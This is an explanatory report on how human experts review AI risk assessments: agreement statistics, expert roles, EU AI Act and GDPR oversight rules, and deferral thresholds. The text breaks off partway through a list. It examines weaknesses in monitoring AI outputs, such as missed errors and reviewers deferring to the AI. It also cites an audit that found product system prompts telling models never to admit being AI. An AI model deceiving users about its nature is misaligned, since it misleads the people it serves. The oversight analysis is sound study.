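# Human experts in AI-based risk assessment: when they step in, how they review, and what their corrections change

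## What is an AI-based risk assessment, and what does it mean to validate one?

A risk assessment is a reasoned judgement of how likely some harm is and how serious it would be. Companies write them before releasing a product, regulators write them when deciding what to inspect, and hospitals and child protection services write them about individual people. Experts in the relevant field used to do this work. Large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text in response to instructions, can now do much of it. They take a description of a case and return a rating with reasons within seconds.

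In an AI-based risk assessment, an AI assessor produces the rating, score or probability. The AI assessor is a model of this kind, or a chain of software around one. Usually an expert reviewer, a person with knowledge of the field, checks its output, corrects it or makes the final decision. An assessment that combines the two is called a semi-automated assessment.

### The steps of a semi-automated assessment

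Details differ between organisations, but most such assessments go through something like these six steps:

1. Describe the case. A person or the model sets down what the assessment is about, in a fixed form, so that raters can compare one case with another.
2. Rate the risk. The AI assessor assigns a category, a score or a probability.
3. Justify the rating. The assessor adds reasons and, where a law or standard applies, the relevant clause.
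4. Review. An expert reads the case, the rating and the reasons, or some of these.
5. Decide. Someone with the authority to do so accepts the rating or replaces it with another, which is an override.
6. Record. The organisation files the rating, the reasons and any change, so that an outsider can later work out who decided what.

Too little detail in the description at step 1 causes problems in later steps. In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2025) had a language model rate 138 uses of facial recognition, then checked the ratings with the help of compliance experts. The human reviewers agreed with the model on 90% of the uses. For the other 14, they found too little information to settle the risk level, but the model had rated all 14 low-risk.

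The standard in that study, and in much of the research on AI assessors, was the European Union's AI Act, because the law sorts uses of AI into levels and attaches duties to them. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour. A longer list of uses, most of them listed in the Act's Annex III, counts as high-risk, including uses in education, employment, policing and critical infrastructure. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Most other uses carry few duties or none. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the law has three levels (unacceptable, high and minimal), and the organisations that provide or deploy a system have to classify it themselves. Many guides add a fourth level, "limited risk", for systems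 such as chatbots that must meet some transparency requirements towards their users, but Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) point out in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* that the term has no legal definition.

People also find it hard to classify AI systems under the Act. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched or logged 78 practitioners at a large company as they classified systems with a web tool that led them through the law question by question. The practitioners struggled with the legal definitions and with whether the Act covered their system at all.

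### What "validate" can mean

Validating an AI assessor can mean either case review or system validation. Case review means checking one assessment, before or after it takes effect. System validation means testing the assessor on a sample of cases to see how reliable it is overall. Neither can replace the other. A reviewer who corrects one wrong rating does not learn how many others went through, and a company that tests its assessor on a thousand cases and finds 95% of the ratings right still does not know whether a particular new rating is right. The 95% also holds only for the model, instructions, version of the rules and type of case that were tested, so the assessor has to be tested again if any of these changes.

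Most tests of this kind measure agreement, the share of cases in which the AI assessor and a human gave the same rating. Accuracy is the share in which the assessor's rating is right. The two are equal only if the human is always right, which is a strong assumption. In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) asked people in compliance and legal roles to check risk ratings by GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of 2023, and treated the view of two out of three as correct. GPT-4 gave a high-risk rating to identifying suspects in video footage for a criminal investigation. Two checkers thought the law banned this use on privacy grounds, and the third wanted to lower the rating to low risk. Under the two-out-of-three rule, GPT-4's rating was an error. But the ban applies to real-time identification and the footage was recorded, so GPT-4's rating was better on the text of the law.

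Virgolin and colleagues ran into a milder form of the same problem. They put 110 questions about the AI Act to eight AI systems and marked the answers against criteria written by experts. One question asked whether an AI system counts as high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III but only structures information or removes duplicates. The criteria required a clear no. The tested systems tended to answer "not necessarily" and failed in 45 of 48 judgements, though the researchers concede that this may partly reflect the preferences of whoever wrote the criteria.

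Errors also differ in direction. A miss is a case rated less risky than it is, and a false alarm is a case rated more risky than it is. Under the AI Act, a miss can put a system on the market without the safeguards it needs, while a false alarm burdens a harmless product with paperwork. Which error matters more depends on the use. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of AI that predicts skin cancer, where the priority may be to have as few misses (false negatives) as possible.

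A useful test therefore reports results for each risk level separately. Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, did so for a fairly small open model, using two measures. Recall is the share of the cases truly at a given level that the assessor put there. Precision is the share of the cases it put there that truly belong. On 339 invented scenarios, recall for the high-risk level was 0.88 and precision 0.82. For the minimal level recall was only 0.29, which means that of 99 harmless scenarios the assessor recognised about 29 and gave the other 70 or so a higher rating than they deserved. The overall share of correct ratings was 71%. An office that used this tool would waste a lot of time on harmless systems, but it would overlook at most ten or so of the 86 high-risk ones. (The "true" levels deserve some caution, since another language model had written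 the scenarios to order, so many for each level.)

### GPT-4 and 138 uses of phones and wearables

*Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (Constantinides, Bogucka and colleagues, 2024), a study from Nokia Bell Labs, covers most of the six steps on a single set of cases and gives enough detail for readers to analyze its agreement figures. The researchers wanted a cheaper way to assess the risks and benefits of AI in mobile and wearable devices, which usually requires expensive experts. They wrote three sets of instructions for GPT-4.

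With the first set, GPT-4 generated three uses of AI in each of 46 areas of life, 138 in all. It described each use by its domain, purpose, technical capability, the user of the AI and the person subject to it. For example, these could be health, monitoring fitness, tracking of mood and stress, doctors, and patients. With the second set, GPT-4 had to act as an expert on AI Act compliance, using supplied text from the Act. It had to describe the system briefly, classify it as unacceptable, high or low risk, justify the choice and cite the article. With the third set, it had to identify which of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, such as good health or reduced inequalities, the use would serve.

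Two of the authors, whose experience was in mobile and wearable computing, read up on the Act and classified the risk of all 138 uses. They agreed with GPT-4 on 85%. They discussed the remaining 15% with their team and then took them to a compliance expert, an academic at TU Delft, who confirmed that GPT-4 had been wrong. The expert saw only these disputed cases, so the check could not reveal uses that the two authors and GPT-4 had misclassified in the same way.

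The last party was a group of nine people with legal jobs, recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Each person rated 46 uses, so every use got three ratings, and the rating that at least two people gave counted as the group's. GPT-4 agreed with that majority on 92.75% of the uses. The three raters were unanimous on only 48%, or about 66 of the 138 uses. They tended to disagree about uses that raised privacy, security or ethical concerns, such as tracking children or the elderly, which are the uses where an assessment matters most.

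### What the 85% consists of

Fifteen percent of 138 is about 21 uses. Constantinides and colleagues report that these errors all went the same way: GPT-4 had rated as low-risk what should have been high-risk. The uses concerned vulnerable groups, personalisation, government and democracy, and critical infrastructure such as energy. The authors give 80 of the 138 uses as high-risk, and their final list has about that many, so 80 appears to be the count after corrections. That is enough to rebuild the result:

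| Authors' final rating | GPT-4: high-risk | GPT-4: low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 59 | 21 | 80 |
| Low-risk | 0 | 57 | 57 |

GPT-4 and the researchers both rated one further use, surveillance with mobile cameras in public spaces, as unacceptable. Their ratings matched in 117 of 138 cases (59 + 57 + 1), or 85%. But GPT-4 identified only 59 of the 80 high-risk uses, or 74%.

The 85% agreement figure doesn't show which kind of error GPT-4 made. If the same 21 errors had gone the other way, with GPT-4 rating 21 harmless uses as high-risk, agreement would still have been 85%, but GPT-4 would have caught all 80 high-risk uses. The tool that Davvetas and colleagues tested was right less often overall (71%), yet it identified 88% of the high-risk cases it was given. The two studies used different cases and categories, so this comparison doesn't rank the models, but it does show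 that the overall percentage is a poor guide to how many dangerous cases an assessor misses.

The table also shows that all of GPT-4's errors were among the 78 uses it rated low-risk, where more than a quarter of the ratings were wrong. An organisation short of experts might have them review only the cases that the AI assessor rates high-risk, since those carry the legal duties. In this study, such a reviewer would have found all 59 ratings correct and formed a high opinion of GPT-4. The same problem arises wherever the risk rating decides how much human attention a system gets afterwards. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) proposes a scheme like this, in which low-risk systems run on their own and people step in only when something looks wrong. A high-risk system wrongly rated low-risk would then also be supervised less closely.

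### Why 92.75% is weaker evidence than 85%

The legal group's figure is probably the less informative of the two, although it looks better and comes from better-qualified people. The survey showed each participant GPT-4's rating and justification and asked whether they agreed. Their judgements were therefore not blind, meaning made without seeing the AI assessor's answer, and a reviewer who has seen the answer may drift towards it.

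The numbers fit that worry. Agreement of 92.75% means 128 uses out of 138, so the legal majority changed 10 ratings, while the researchers and their compliance expert had changed about 21. Even if all 10 changes fell among those 21, the majority accepted at least 11 ratings that the researchers and their expert had changed. Participants had about a minute per use, during which they also had to answer how realistic the use was and which of the 17 goals it served. The researchers planted an obviously wrong label, a social scoring system marked as low-risk, and excluded anyone who failed to correct it. That screens out people who click through without reading, but it does not test whether the others would notice a subtle error.

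In *ExploreGen*, Herdel and colleagues, an overlapping team, used the same design and found 94.5% agreement with GPT-4, although participants agreed only moderately with one another. They remark that participants "might have defaulted to the provided labels". Their list of 138 facial recognition uses is probably the same one used in *Atlas of AI Risks*, since both have the same breakdown (10 banned, 66 high-risk, 62 lower). Agreement in *Atlas of AI Risks* was 90%. Different people did the checking, which may be as good an explanation for the gap as any other.

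The legal group may instead have been right about the 11 ratings, and the authors too strict. The authors' criteria included the impact on privacy and the likelihood of harm, whereas under the Act the rating depends mostly on whether a use is on its lists. Some ratings in the authors' final list do look wrong under current law. Three uses for soldiers are marked as high-risk (training with virtual reality headsets, smart glasses for the battlefield and belts that monitor health), but the Act exempts military systems. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore gave their own tool an "out of scope" answer, which GPT-4 and its checkers did not have. So the 74% measures agreement with one team's list of high-risk uses, and would change with a different list.

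The law has also changed. Many entries in the list cite numbered amendments to the draft Act. The final text came out in July 2024, the EU amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The European Commission has drafted guidelines with examples of what is and is not high-risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 as the date from which the rules for Annex III systems apply. Anyone who repeated the study today would first have to redo the human ratings.

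GPT-4 did much worse on benefits. The two authors agreed with its choice of development goals 61% of the time and the legal group 37.89%. The three legal raters picked identical goals for only 11% of the uses. The counting method may partly explain the legal group's low figure, since the researchers pooled every goal that any of the three had named, and a pooled list is harder to match than a majority vote. Constantinides and colleagues also suggest that a legal background helps little with development goals. The same reviewers agreed with the same model 93% of the time on one question and 38% on another, so a good result for the risk ratings is no reason to trust the rest of an assessment.

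GPT-4's scores are out of date. In the 2026 test by Virgolin and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, together with software that looks up passages of the Act, met about 95% of the experts' criteria and gave a fully correct answer to 89% of the questions. A current model would very likely beat GPT-4 on the 138 uses too, although rating cases under a law is a different task from answering questions about it. We can't tell from an overall score whether its remaining errors would again be misses.

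### The advice, and what it leaves open

Constantinides and colleagues conclude that the AI should make the initial assessment and human experts the final judgement. They recommend that others who want to work this way describe each use in the five-part form, have experts validate the output "with clear intervention protocols", and maintain continuous feedback between the AI's assessments and the human ones.

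Only the five-part description is ready to use. An intervention protocol has to settle in advance when a case goes to a human and what that human may do, and the study proposes none. It does not specify which kinds of case should always go to an expert, what level of doubt should send one there, or who decides when the expert and the authors disagree. In practice, the team followed an informal rule and brought in the compliance expert wherever the two authors had rejected GPT-4's rating. That rule works only if two people have already rated every case by hand, which is the work the method was supposed to save. The team corrected the 21 ratings in its own list but describes no way for those corrections to improve GPT-4's later ratings.

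## Where in the process can an expert stand, and where does the law require one?

Constantinides and colleagues want a human expert to make the final judgement, but an expert can do at least six other jobs in a semi-automated assessment: write the criteria, judge cases in parallel with the AI assessor, check its outputs, settle disagreements, audit a sample or hear appeals. An organisation has to choose among these jobs before it can write an intervention rule, because each one exposes different errors and adds a different amount of work as the number of cases grows.

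### Seven jobs for an expert

An expert can write the criteria for what counts as high-risk before there are any cases. The AI assessor applies these criteria to everything it rates, so one correction to them can fix hundreds of ratings. The criteria need to be precise. In *MENTOR*, Shan, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a system that gives language models expert-written safety rules for education, finance and management, arranged in a tree four levels deep. They argue that a broad rule such as "Promote Fair Competition" may not flag a question about coordinating prices to keep a market stable, whereas a specific rule on price-fixing between competitors would. However, the person who writes the criteria can't catch a misread fact in a particular case or a kind of case that nobody foresaw. The work grows with the number of rules and amendments, and hardly at all with the number of cases.

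An expert can also rate the same cases as the AI assessor without seeing its ratings. This is the most thorough way to find errors, since the AI's ratings can't influence the expert, who may rate a risk higher or lower than the AI did. It misses errors that both make for the same reason, for example because the case description omits a crucial fact. A disagreement also doesn't show who is right. And the expert must assess every case in full, as if there were no AI assessor, so few organisations could do this for more than a sample.

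Checking an output takes an expert less time than assessing the case from scratch, because the rating and its reasons are already written, but the work still grows in proportion to the number of cases. A checker can spot a citation to the wrong clause, or reasons that don't support the rating. Omissions are harder to spot. If the task is to find all the risks in a long document, the checker sees the risks that the AI assessor found and has to notice any it missed.

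An adjudicator reviews only the cases on which two earlier assessors disagreed, for example 15% of the total. That share shrinks as the assessors improve. But like the compliance expert in the Nokia Bell Labs study, the adjudicator never sees mistakes that the earlier assessors share.

In an audit sample, the expert reviews randomly chosen cases, including those that nobody doubted, and can find errors that everyone else shared. The number of checks needed depends mostly on how precisely the organisation wants to know the error rate, and much less on how many cases there are. But an expert who audits 2% of cases will find only about 2% of the errors. The rest remain unless the audit reveals a pattern that someone can fix at the source.

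Unlike a checker, the person who makes the final decision has the power to override. They can also consider factors that the criteria leave out, such as when a product is legally low-risk but the company still shouldn't sell it. Each case needs its own decision, so the work again grows with the number of cases. In practice, the decision-maker often has the least information despite having the most authority, because they receive a summary.

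Appeals come after the decision has taken effect, and only when someone objects. Most people who object have suffered a false alarm. Someone whom a fraud detection system wrongly flags has reason to complain, but a company whose dangerous product got a low risk rating does not. An expert who only hears appeals will therefore see few cases where the system missed a real risk.

The 138 uses of phones and wearables from that study, where all 21 of GPT-4's errors were misses, show how large the differences can be. Suppose that an expert who would always arrive at the researchers' final ratings had done one of these jobs:

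| The expert's job | Cases the expert sees | Misses found (of 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging every case blind | 138 | 21 |
| Checking every output | 138 | up to 21 |
| Checking only the high-risk and banned ratings | 60 | 0 |
| Adjudicating disagreements | 21 | 21 |
| Auditing a random fifth | 28 | about 4 |
| Hearing appeals | few | probably 0 |

The table leaves out the two people who had already rated every case, which is the only reason adjudication appears to take so little work. The figure for checking outputs is given as "up to" because GPT-4's answer may sway the expert.

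### Why "in the loop" is too coarse

Policy documents usually describe human involvement with three labels. As Kandikatla and Radeljić define them, a human in the loop takes an active part in the system's decisions. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself and steps in when something looks wrong. A human in command holds ultimate authority over the system.

Their own examples show how little the labels specify. For "in command", a researcher reviews an AI's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, then approves, changes or rejects them. For "in the loop", a researcher does nearly the same job, reviewing an AI's selection of trial participants and confirming it or not. For "on the loop", an AI processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes those it can't handle to a human. This is deferral, and a human who sees only the cases that the system flags as difficult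 isn't really supervising it.

Readers can't tell from any of the labels whether the experts see the AI assessor's answer before forming their own view, which cases reach them, or what they may change. A company where an expert spends an hour on each case and a company where a clerk approves 400 ratings a day could both truthfully report a human in the loop.

Organisations also put people into these systems for different purposes. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) cites a 2023 article by Crootof and colleagues that distinguishes several, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, taking responsibility for them and slowing them down. It helps an organisation to write down which purpose each person is there for, because someone correcting errors needs time to read the case, while someone taking responsibility can do so without reading it.

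### Three rounds for auditing system prompts

Real assessments usually combine several jobs. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) audited the system prompts of 88 commercial AI products. These are the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything, and some work against the user. One instruction told the model never to say that it was an AI. The auditors labelled instructions as protective or problematic under eight headings, such as privacy and truthfulness.

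The model and the people worked from the same written guidelines. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.6 went through each prompt once per heading and proposed labels. It was told to include anything that might be relevant, because missing an instruction is worse than including a superfluous one, which a human can delete. In the second round, six trained annotators accepted, rejected or changed the proposals, and could add instructions the model had missed. In the third, three experts met to settle the labels, and kept "problematic" only if all three agreed. The final set contains 2,420 labels, 74 of them problematic, and 34 of the 88 products had at least one problematic label. The experts set aside another 29 instructions as a grey area, including one never to suggest ending a conversation.

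This division of labour makes sense, but it has a thin spot in the middle. Each annotator worked alone on a share of the prompts. The experts reviewed only what the annotators had kept, so a single person could remove a problematic instruction for good. The annotators had agreed closely in a trial beforehand (0.933), though on only 20 instructions. If those had the same mix as the final set, in which 97% of the labels are protective, and if the figure is a simple percentage, then people who called almost everything protective would have scored well too. Lin and colleagues don't report how many proposals each round removed or added, so we can't tell how much the experts contributed. (Their abstract gives the number of instructions reviewed as 3,249, which may be a count from before the last round.)

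The unanimity rule also influences which errors remain. Suppose that each expert, judging alone, recognises a truly problematic instruction 90% of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the choice of voting rule has these effects:

| Votes needed for "problematic" | Problematic instructions caught | Harmless instructions wrongly labelled |
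|---|---|---|
| All three | 73% | 0.1% |
| At least two | 97% | 2.8% |
| At least one | 99.9% | 27% |

Experts who meet and talk aren't independent, so the real differences are probably smaller, but in the same direction. Requiring unanimity gives few false alarms but more misses. Lin and colleagues chose it because a wrong "problematic" label could unjustly harm a product's reputation. They weigh this against the harm of overlooking a protective instruction, which is small, but don't discuss the harm of overlooking a problematic one. The rule is defensible for an audit that publicly ranks companies, but an internal safety review probably shouldn't copy it, because there one expert's objection should be enough to hold a case back for a closer look.

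### A blind panel with a senior adjudicator

In *MENTOR*, by contrast, the reviewers judged each question without seeing which decision the model that generated it preferred. Shan and colleagues needed test questions whose danger is hidden. In one example, a student admires Harry Potter's scar and asks whether any medicine in the school lab would make "this process" less painful. Software produced about 10,000 candidate questions. After automatic screening, three annotators with expertise in the field reviewed the candidates independently. Each annotator named the risk, described what a safe answer would do, rated how severe and how realistic the case was, and wrote down their reasons. The majority decided whether to accept a question. Repairable questions went through review again, and a senior adjudicator settled the remaining disagreements. The final set contained 3,000 questions.

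The panel reviewed test material, not live assessments, but an organisation could use the same arrangement for real cases. The first stage would require most of the experts' work. The 3,000 accepted questions took at least 9,000 expert judgements, not counting those on rejected questions.

Three people voting on a yes-or-no question always produce a majority, so the senior expert who adjudicated presumably settled other kinds of disputes, such as which risk a question contained or how to repair it. A question could therefore have passed by two votes to one without the senior expert seeing it. Organisations that want their senior expert to look at close calls have to send that person every split vote, and should expect to pay for the extra reviews.

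When a model and a person disagree about whether an answer is safe, the person can be wrong. In another part of their study, Shan and colleagues compared a model's safety judgements with existing human labels on 6,202 answers. The model flagged 1,275 answers that people had marked as safe, and marked as safe only 9 that people had marked as risky. Independent adjudicators then examined a random sample of 255 of the 1,275 and agreed with the model on 93.3% of them, or about 238. They did not check the 1,585 answers that both the model and the people had called safe, so they would not have found any risky answers that both had missed.

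### Certifying computer security with eight models

In the third example, experts act mainly at the end. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes IT-Grundschutz, a standard that organisations use to build a security concept and have it certified. A European directive on network security, NIS2, raises the number of German organisations with security duties from about 4,500 to about 29,500, and there are too few certifiers. Muth and Margraf (2025), in *An Approach for a Supporting Multi-LLM System for Automated Certification*, therefore propose to automate the laborious steps with eight language models. One coordinates, two answer questions about the standard and the company, and five work through the tasks in order, from rating how much protection each object needs to drafting a plan of measures. Experts prepare the answers used to test the system, people make regular spot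 checks, and qualified experts still make the final decision.

In a chain like this, an expert who comes in at the end may be too late. Under the standard, a server inherits the protection need of the most sensitive application running on it, and the server room inherits it from the server. Objects with a high need get a separate risk analysis, but those with a normal need usually don't. Suppose the first model wrongly rates an application's need as normal. The server and the room then get the same rating, nobody performs the risk analysis, and the expert receives a plan with no visible gap. The coordinating model probably wouldn't detect the error, because it mainly checks whether the answers have the expected format. A human check straight after the protection ratings would involve much less reading than a review at the end and could stop the error before it spreads.

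Muth and Margraf have built only parts of the system. In a first test, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to match 87 objects from a fictional company to the right modules of the standard. Its first suggestion was correct for 65 objects (74.7%), and the correct module was among its top five for 75. A reviewer who picks from the five suggestions could therefore fix 10 of the 22 errors. For the other 12, the reviewer would have to realise that the right module isn't on the list. Muth and Margraf stress that this was not a full evaluation. Current models would surely do better, but even a longer list of suggestions could omit the right module.

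### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks for

The EU's main rule on human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems and aims "to prevent or minimize the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. These requirements apply in proportion to the risk. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

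So Article 14 requires that someone be able to intervene, but not that anyone look at every output. An organisation could comply by having an expert check every case, or by having one monitor the system and read only some of the cases.

The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. These people examine only matches that the system has proposed, so their judgements aren't blind, and they can catch a false match but not a wanted person whom the system failed to recognise. EU or national lawmakers can lift the requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. Since the police and border authorities are obvious users of such systems, this exemption could be large.

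None of this applies yet at the end of 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Its preamble cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The change took effect on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. All the high-risk requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies.

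Even then, most AI assessors that rate other AI systems will probably fall outside it. The Act's high-risk list includes tools that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for welfare benefits, but not tools that sort a company's products into the Act's risk levels. The company may let a language model do this sorting without an expert, but it is still responsible for a wrong classification, even if the model made it.

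### Decisions about people

European data protection law comes closer to requiring a human in each case. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome.

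Under 2018 guidelines from European data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the machine produces. The employee's involvement has to be more than a token gesture, and the employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency calculated the probability that someone would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the probability can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. In AI-based risk assessment, too, the system typically produces a score about a case and a human formally decides afterwards. If that human nearly always follows a score about a person, a court may treat the score as the decision.

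The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 and has since relaxed it. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* describes the government's proposal to let organisations make decisions by machine alone, as long as the people affected can make representations, ask for meaningful human intervention and challenge the decision. Parliament passed the reform as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling and lets ministers add detail by regulation. In effect, the reform moves much of the human's work from before the decision to after it, when an expert reviews the decisions people challenge.

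Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both houses, has since considered what "meaningful" should require. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published in September 2026, concludes that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". As Crick summarises the passage, a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Taken literally, this demanding standard favours blind judgement, since people who have read the rating first can't easily know what they would have thought without it. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser to a British government department but writes in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

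The committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The government had two months to reply but made no commitments by the deadline, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, a page by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry. The committee's standard for reviewers is therefore a recommendation, and British organisations can lawfully do less.

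### Accountability without a human in every case

If the law mostly doesn't require an expert in each case, an organisation could instead take responsibility for the AI assessor as a whole. It would test the assessor before use, audit a random sample of its assessments, hear appeals and name someone responsible for the error rate. Meta has automated part of its product reviews. Lin and colleagues suggest a comparable approach for system prompts, in which independent auditors examine and certify them before launch.

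One argument for this is that it saves experts' time. At ten minutes per case, reviewing 100,000 cases a year takes nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten full-time experts, while auditing 1,000 cases takes about 170 hours. A stronger argument is that reviewers may not provide the oversight they are paid for. Crick cites a 2022 study in which Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that these policies often assume people can do things that the evidence shows they can't do reliably, and that the human's presence then gives false reassurance about a flawed system. Green instead proposes "a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight", as quoted by Kandikatla and Radeljić.

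Human review can also be unfair to the reviewer. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning by Ranisch and colleagues that clinicians and patients may end up in a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for failures that began in an opaque AI system. An employee who approves 400 ratings a day is in a similar position, because their name is on every decision even though nobody could properly examine that many.

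The case against starts with the people who get wrong decisions, even if the organisation is satisfied with a 2% error rate. Appeals are supposed to help them, but appeals come after the harm, and only from people who know that AI was involved. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights' announcement of its report, the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, describes this knowledge as fundamental. Crick points out that even people who have it may get only a general explanation of how the system works, which is little use for contesting a particular result.

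Appeals are even weaker in product assessment. A miss endangers future users and bystanders, who don't know that an assessment took place, and the company that benefits from the low rating won't appeal. An organisation that judges its AI assessor by the appeals it receives would correct the false alarms, but it wouldn't learn about the misses and would conclude that the assessor was working well.

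A random audit finds some of those misses, but it is bad at finding rare ones. Suppose the assessor overlooks a serious danger in one case out of 2,000. That would be about 50 misses among 100,000 cases, yet an audit of 1,000 cases would have only a 39% chance of including even one. Institutional oversight can also become a formality. Crick cites Laux's argument that whether it does depends on competence, information, incentives and organisational capacity, and auditors can lack these as easily as reviewers can.

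These objections are serious, but they don't justify having a human review every case. Case-by-case review is worthwhile where a single mistake would be grave and hard to reverse, and the reviewer has the time, information and power to disagree. The two-person rule for biometric matches meets the first condition, because a wrongful arrest is hard to undo, and probably the second, because matches are few compared with the faces scanned. Most routine ratings meet neither condition, and for those an organisation would probably find more errors if its experts stopped approving outputs and spent the same hours auditing the low ratings and rewriting unclear criteria.

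## When should a case go to a human?

If an organisation's experts can't read every case, it needs an intervention rule to select which ones they read. Constantinides and colleagues asked for such rules but proposed none. The usual starting point is to compare the average loss per case if the AI assessor's rating stands with the average loss if an expert decides.

### The cost rule

Call the AI assessor's chance of error on a case p, and the cost of a wrong rating c. If the rating stands, the case costs p × c on average. A review costs r, and the expert is wrong with probability h, so a case that goes to the expert costs r + h × c. The expert is the cheaper choice when p × c is larger than r + h × c. Dividing by c gives the rule:

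Defer when p > h + r/c.

Suppose a review costs €50, a wrong rating costs €2,000 and the expert is wrong in 5% of cases. The threshold is then 5% + €50/€2,000 = 7.5%. Sending a case to the expert costs €150 on average, €50 for the review and €100 for the expert's errors. A case with a 10% chance of an AI error would cost €200 on average without review, so it goes to the expert. A case with a 6% chance would cost €120, so it stays with the AI assessor.

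The rule goes back to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied how a classifier should trade errors against the share of cases it refuses to decide. According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020), work in this tradition assumes a constant cost of deferring. If an organisation counts only the review fee in that cost, it in effect sets h to zero, and its threshold drops to 2.5%. It would then pay for reviews of cases with a 3% or 4% chance of an AI error, and its experts, who are wrong 5% of the time, would on average make those ratings worse.

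The threshold also can't fall below the expert's error rate, h. If a wrong rating costs €1 million, r/c is close to zero, but the threshold is still just above 5%. When errors are grave, a more accurate expert is therefore worth more than a cheaper one. The value used for h has to be the experts' error rate in their actual work, where they often see the AI assessor's answer. That rate may be higher than their employer assumes.

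### When misses cost more than false alarms

So far a miss and a false alarm cost the same. To separate them, let q be the probability that a case is truly high-risk. A low-risk rating is then wrong with probability q, and a high-risk rating with probability 1 − q. If a false alarm still costs €2,000, a review €50, and the expert misjudges 5% of dangerous cases and 5% of harmless ones, the same comparison of costs gives two thresholds:

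| Cost of a miss | Let a low rating stand if q is below | Let a high rating stand if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| €10,000 | 1.6% | 77% |
| €20,000 | 0.8% | 64% |

The expert decides the cases between the two thresholds. In the bottom row, where a miss counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm, a low rating should go to an expert if there is even a 1% chance that it is wrong, whereas a high rating can stand with a 35% chance of being wrong. The right-hand threshold moves so far because experts sometimes clear a probably dangerous case by mistake, and a miss counts so heavily in this row.

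A ratio of ten isn't extreme. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) studies bank account applications, and in its main setting accepting a fraudulent application costs more than 17 times as much as rejecting an honest one. An organisation in that position should spend much of its review time on cases that its AI assessor rates as low-risk but with slight doubt. To identify those cases, the assessor has to tell a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance, and models are often bad at this.

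### Overconfident models, and a guarantee that works around them

The usual source for p is the model's own confidence. If that confidence is calibrated, then, for example, about 10% of the cases where the model gives a 10% chance of error turn out wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this in *Trust or Escalate* on language models that judge which of two texts is better. GPT-4-turbo agreed with the majority of human annotators on 72% of pairs of chatbot answers, but it was consistently overconfident, by an average of 22 percentage points. Its average stated chance of error would therefore have been about 6%, when the true figure was 28%. Under a 7.5% threshold, a typical case would have stayed with the model.

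Moving the threshold can compensate for confidence scores that are consistently too high, provided they still rank the cases in roughly the right order. When the researchers asked GPT-4-turbo to state its confidence as a number, the ranking was little better than random. A correct judgement had a 55% chance of getting a higher number than an incorrect one, compared with 50% for random numbers. Newer models may well do better, but an organisation can only find out by testing them on its own cases.

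Jung and colleagues propose setting the threshold from data, so that the judgements the model is allowed to make agree with people at a chosen rate. For a target of 90%, the procedure has four steps:

1. People judge a sample of cases (500 in the experiments) from the same source as the cases to come.
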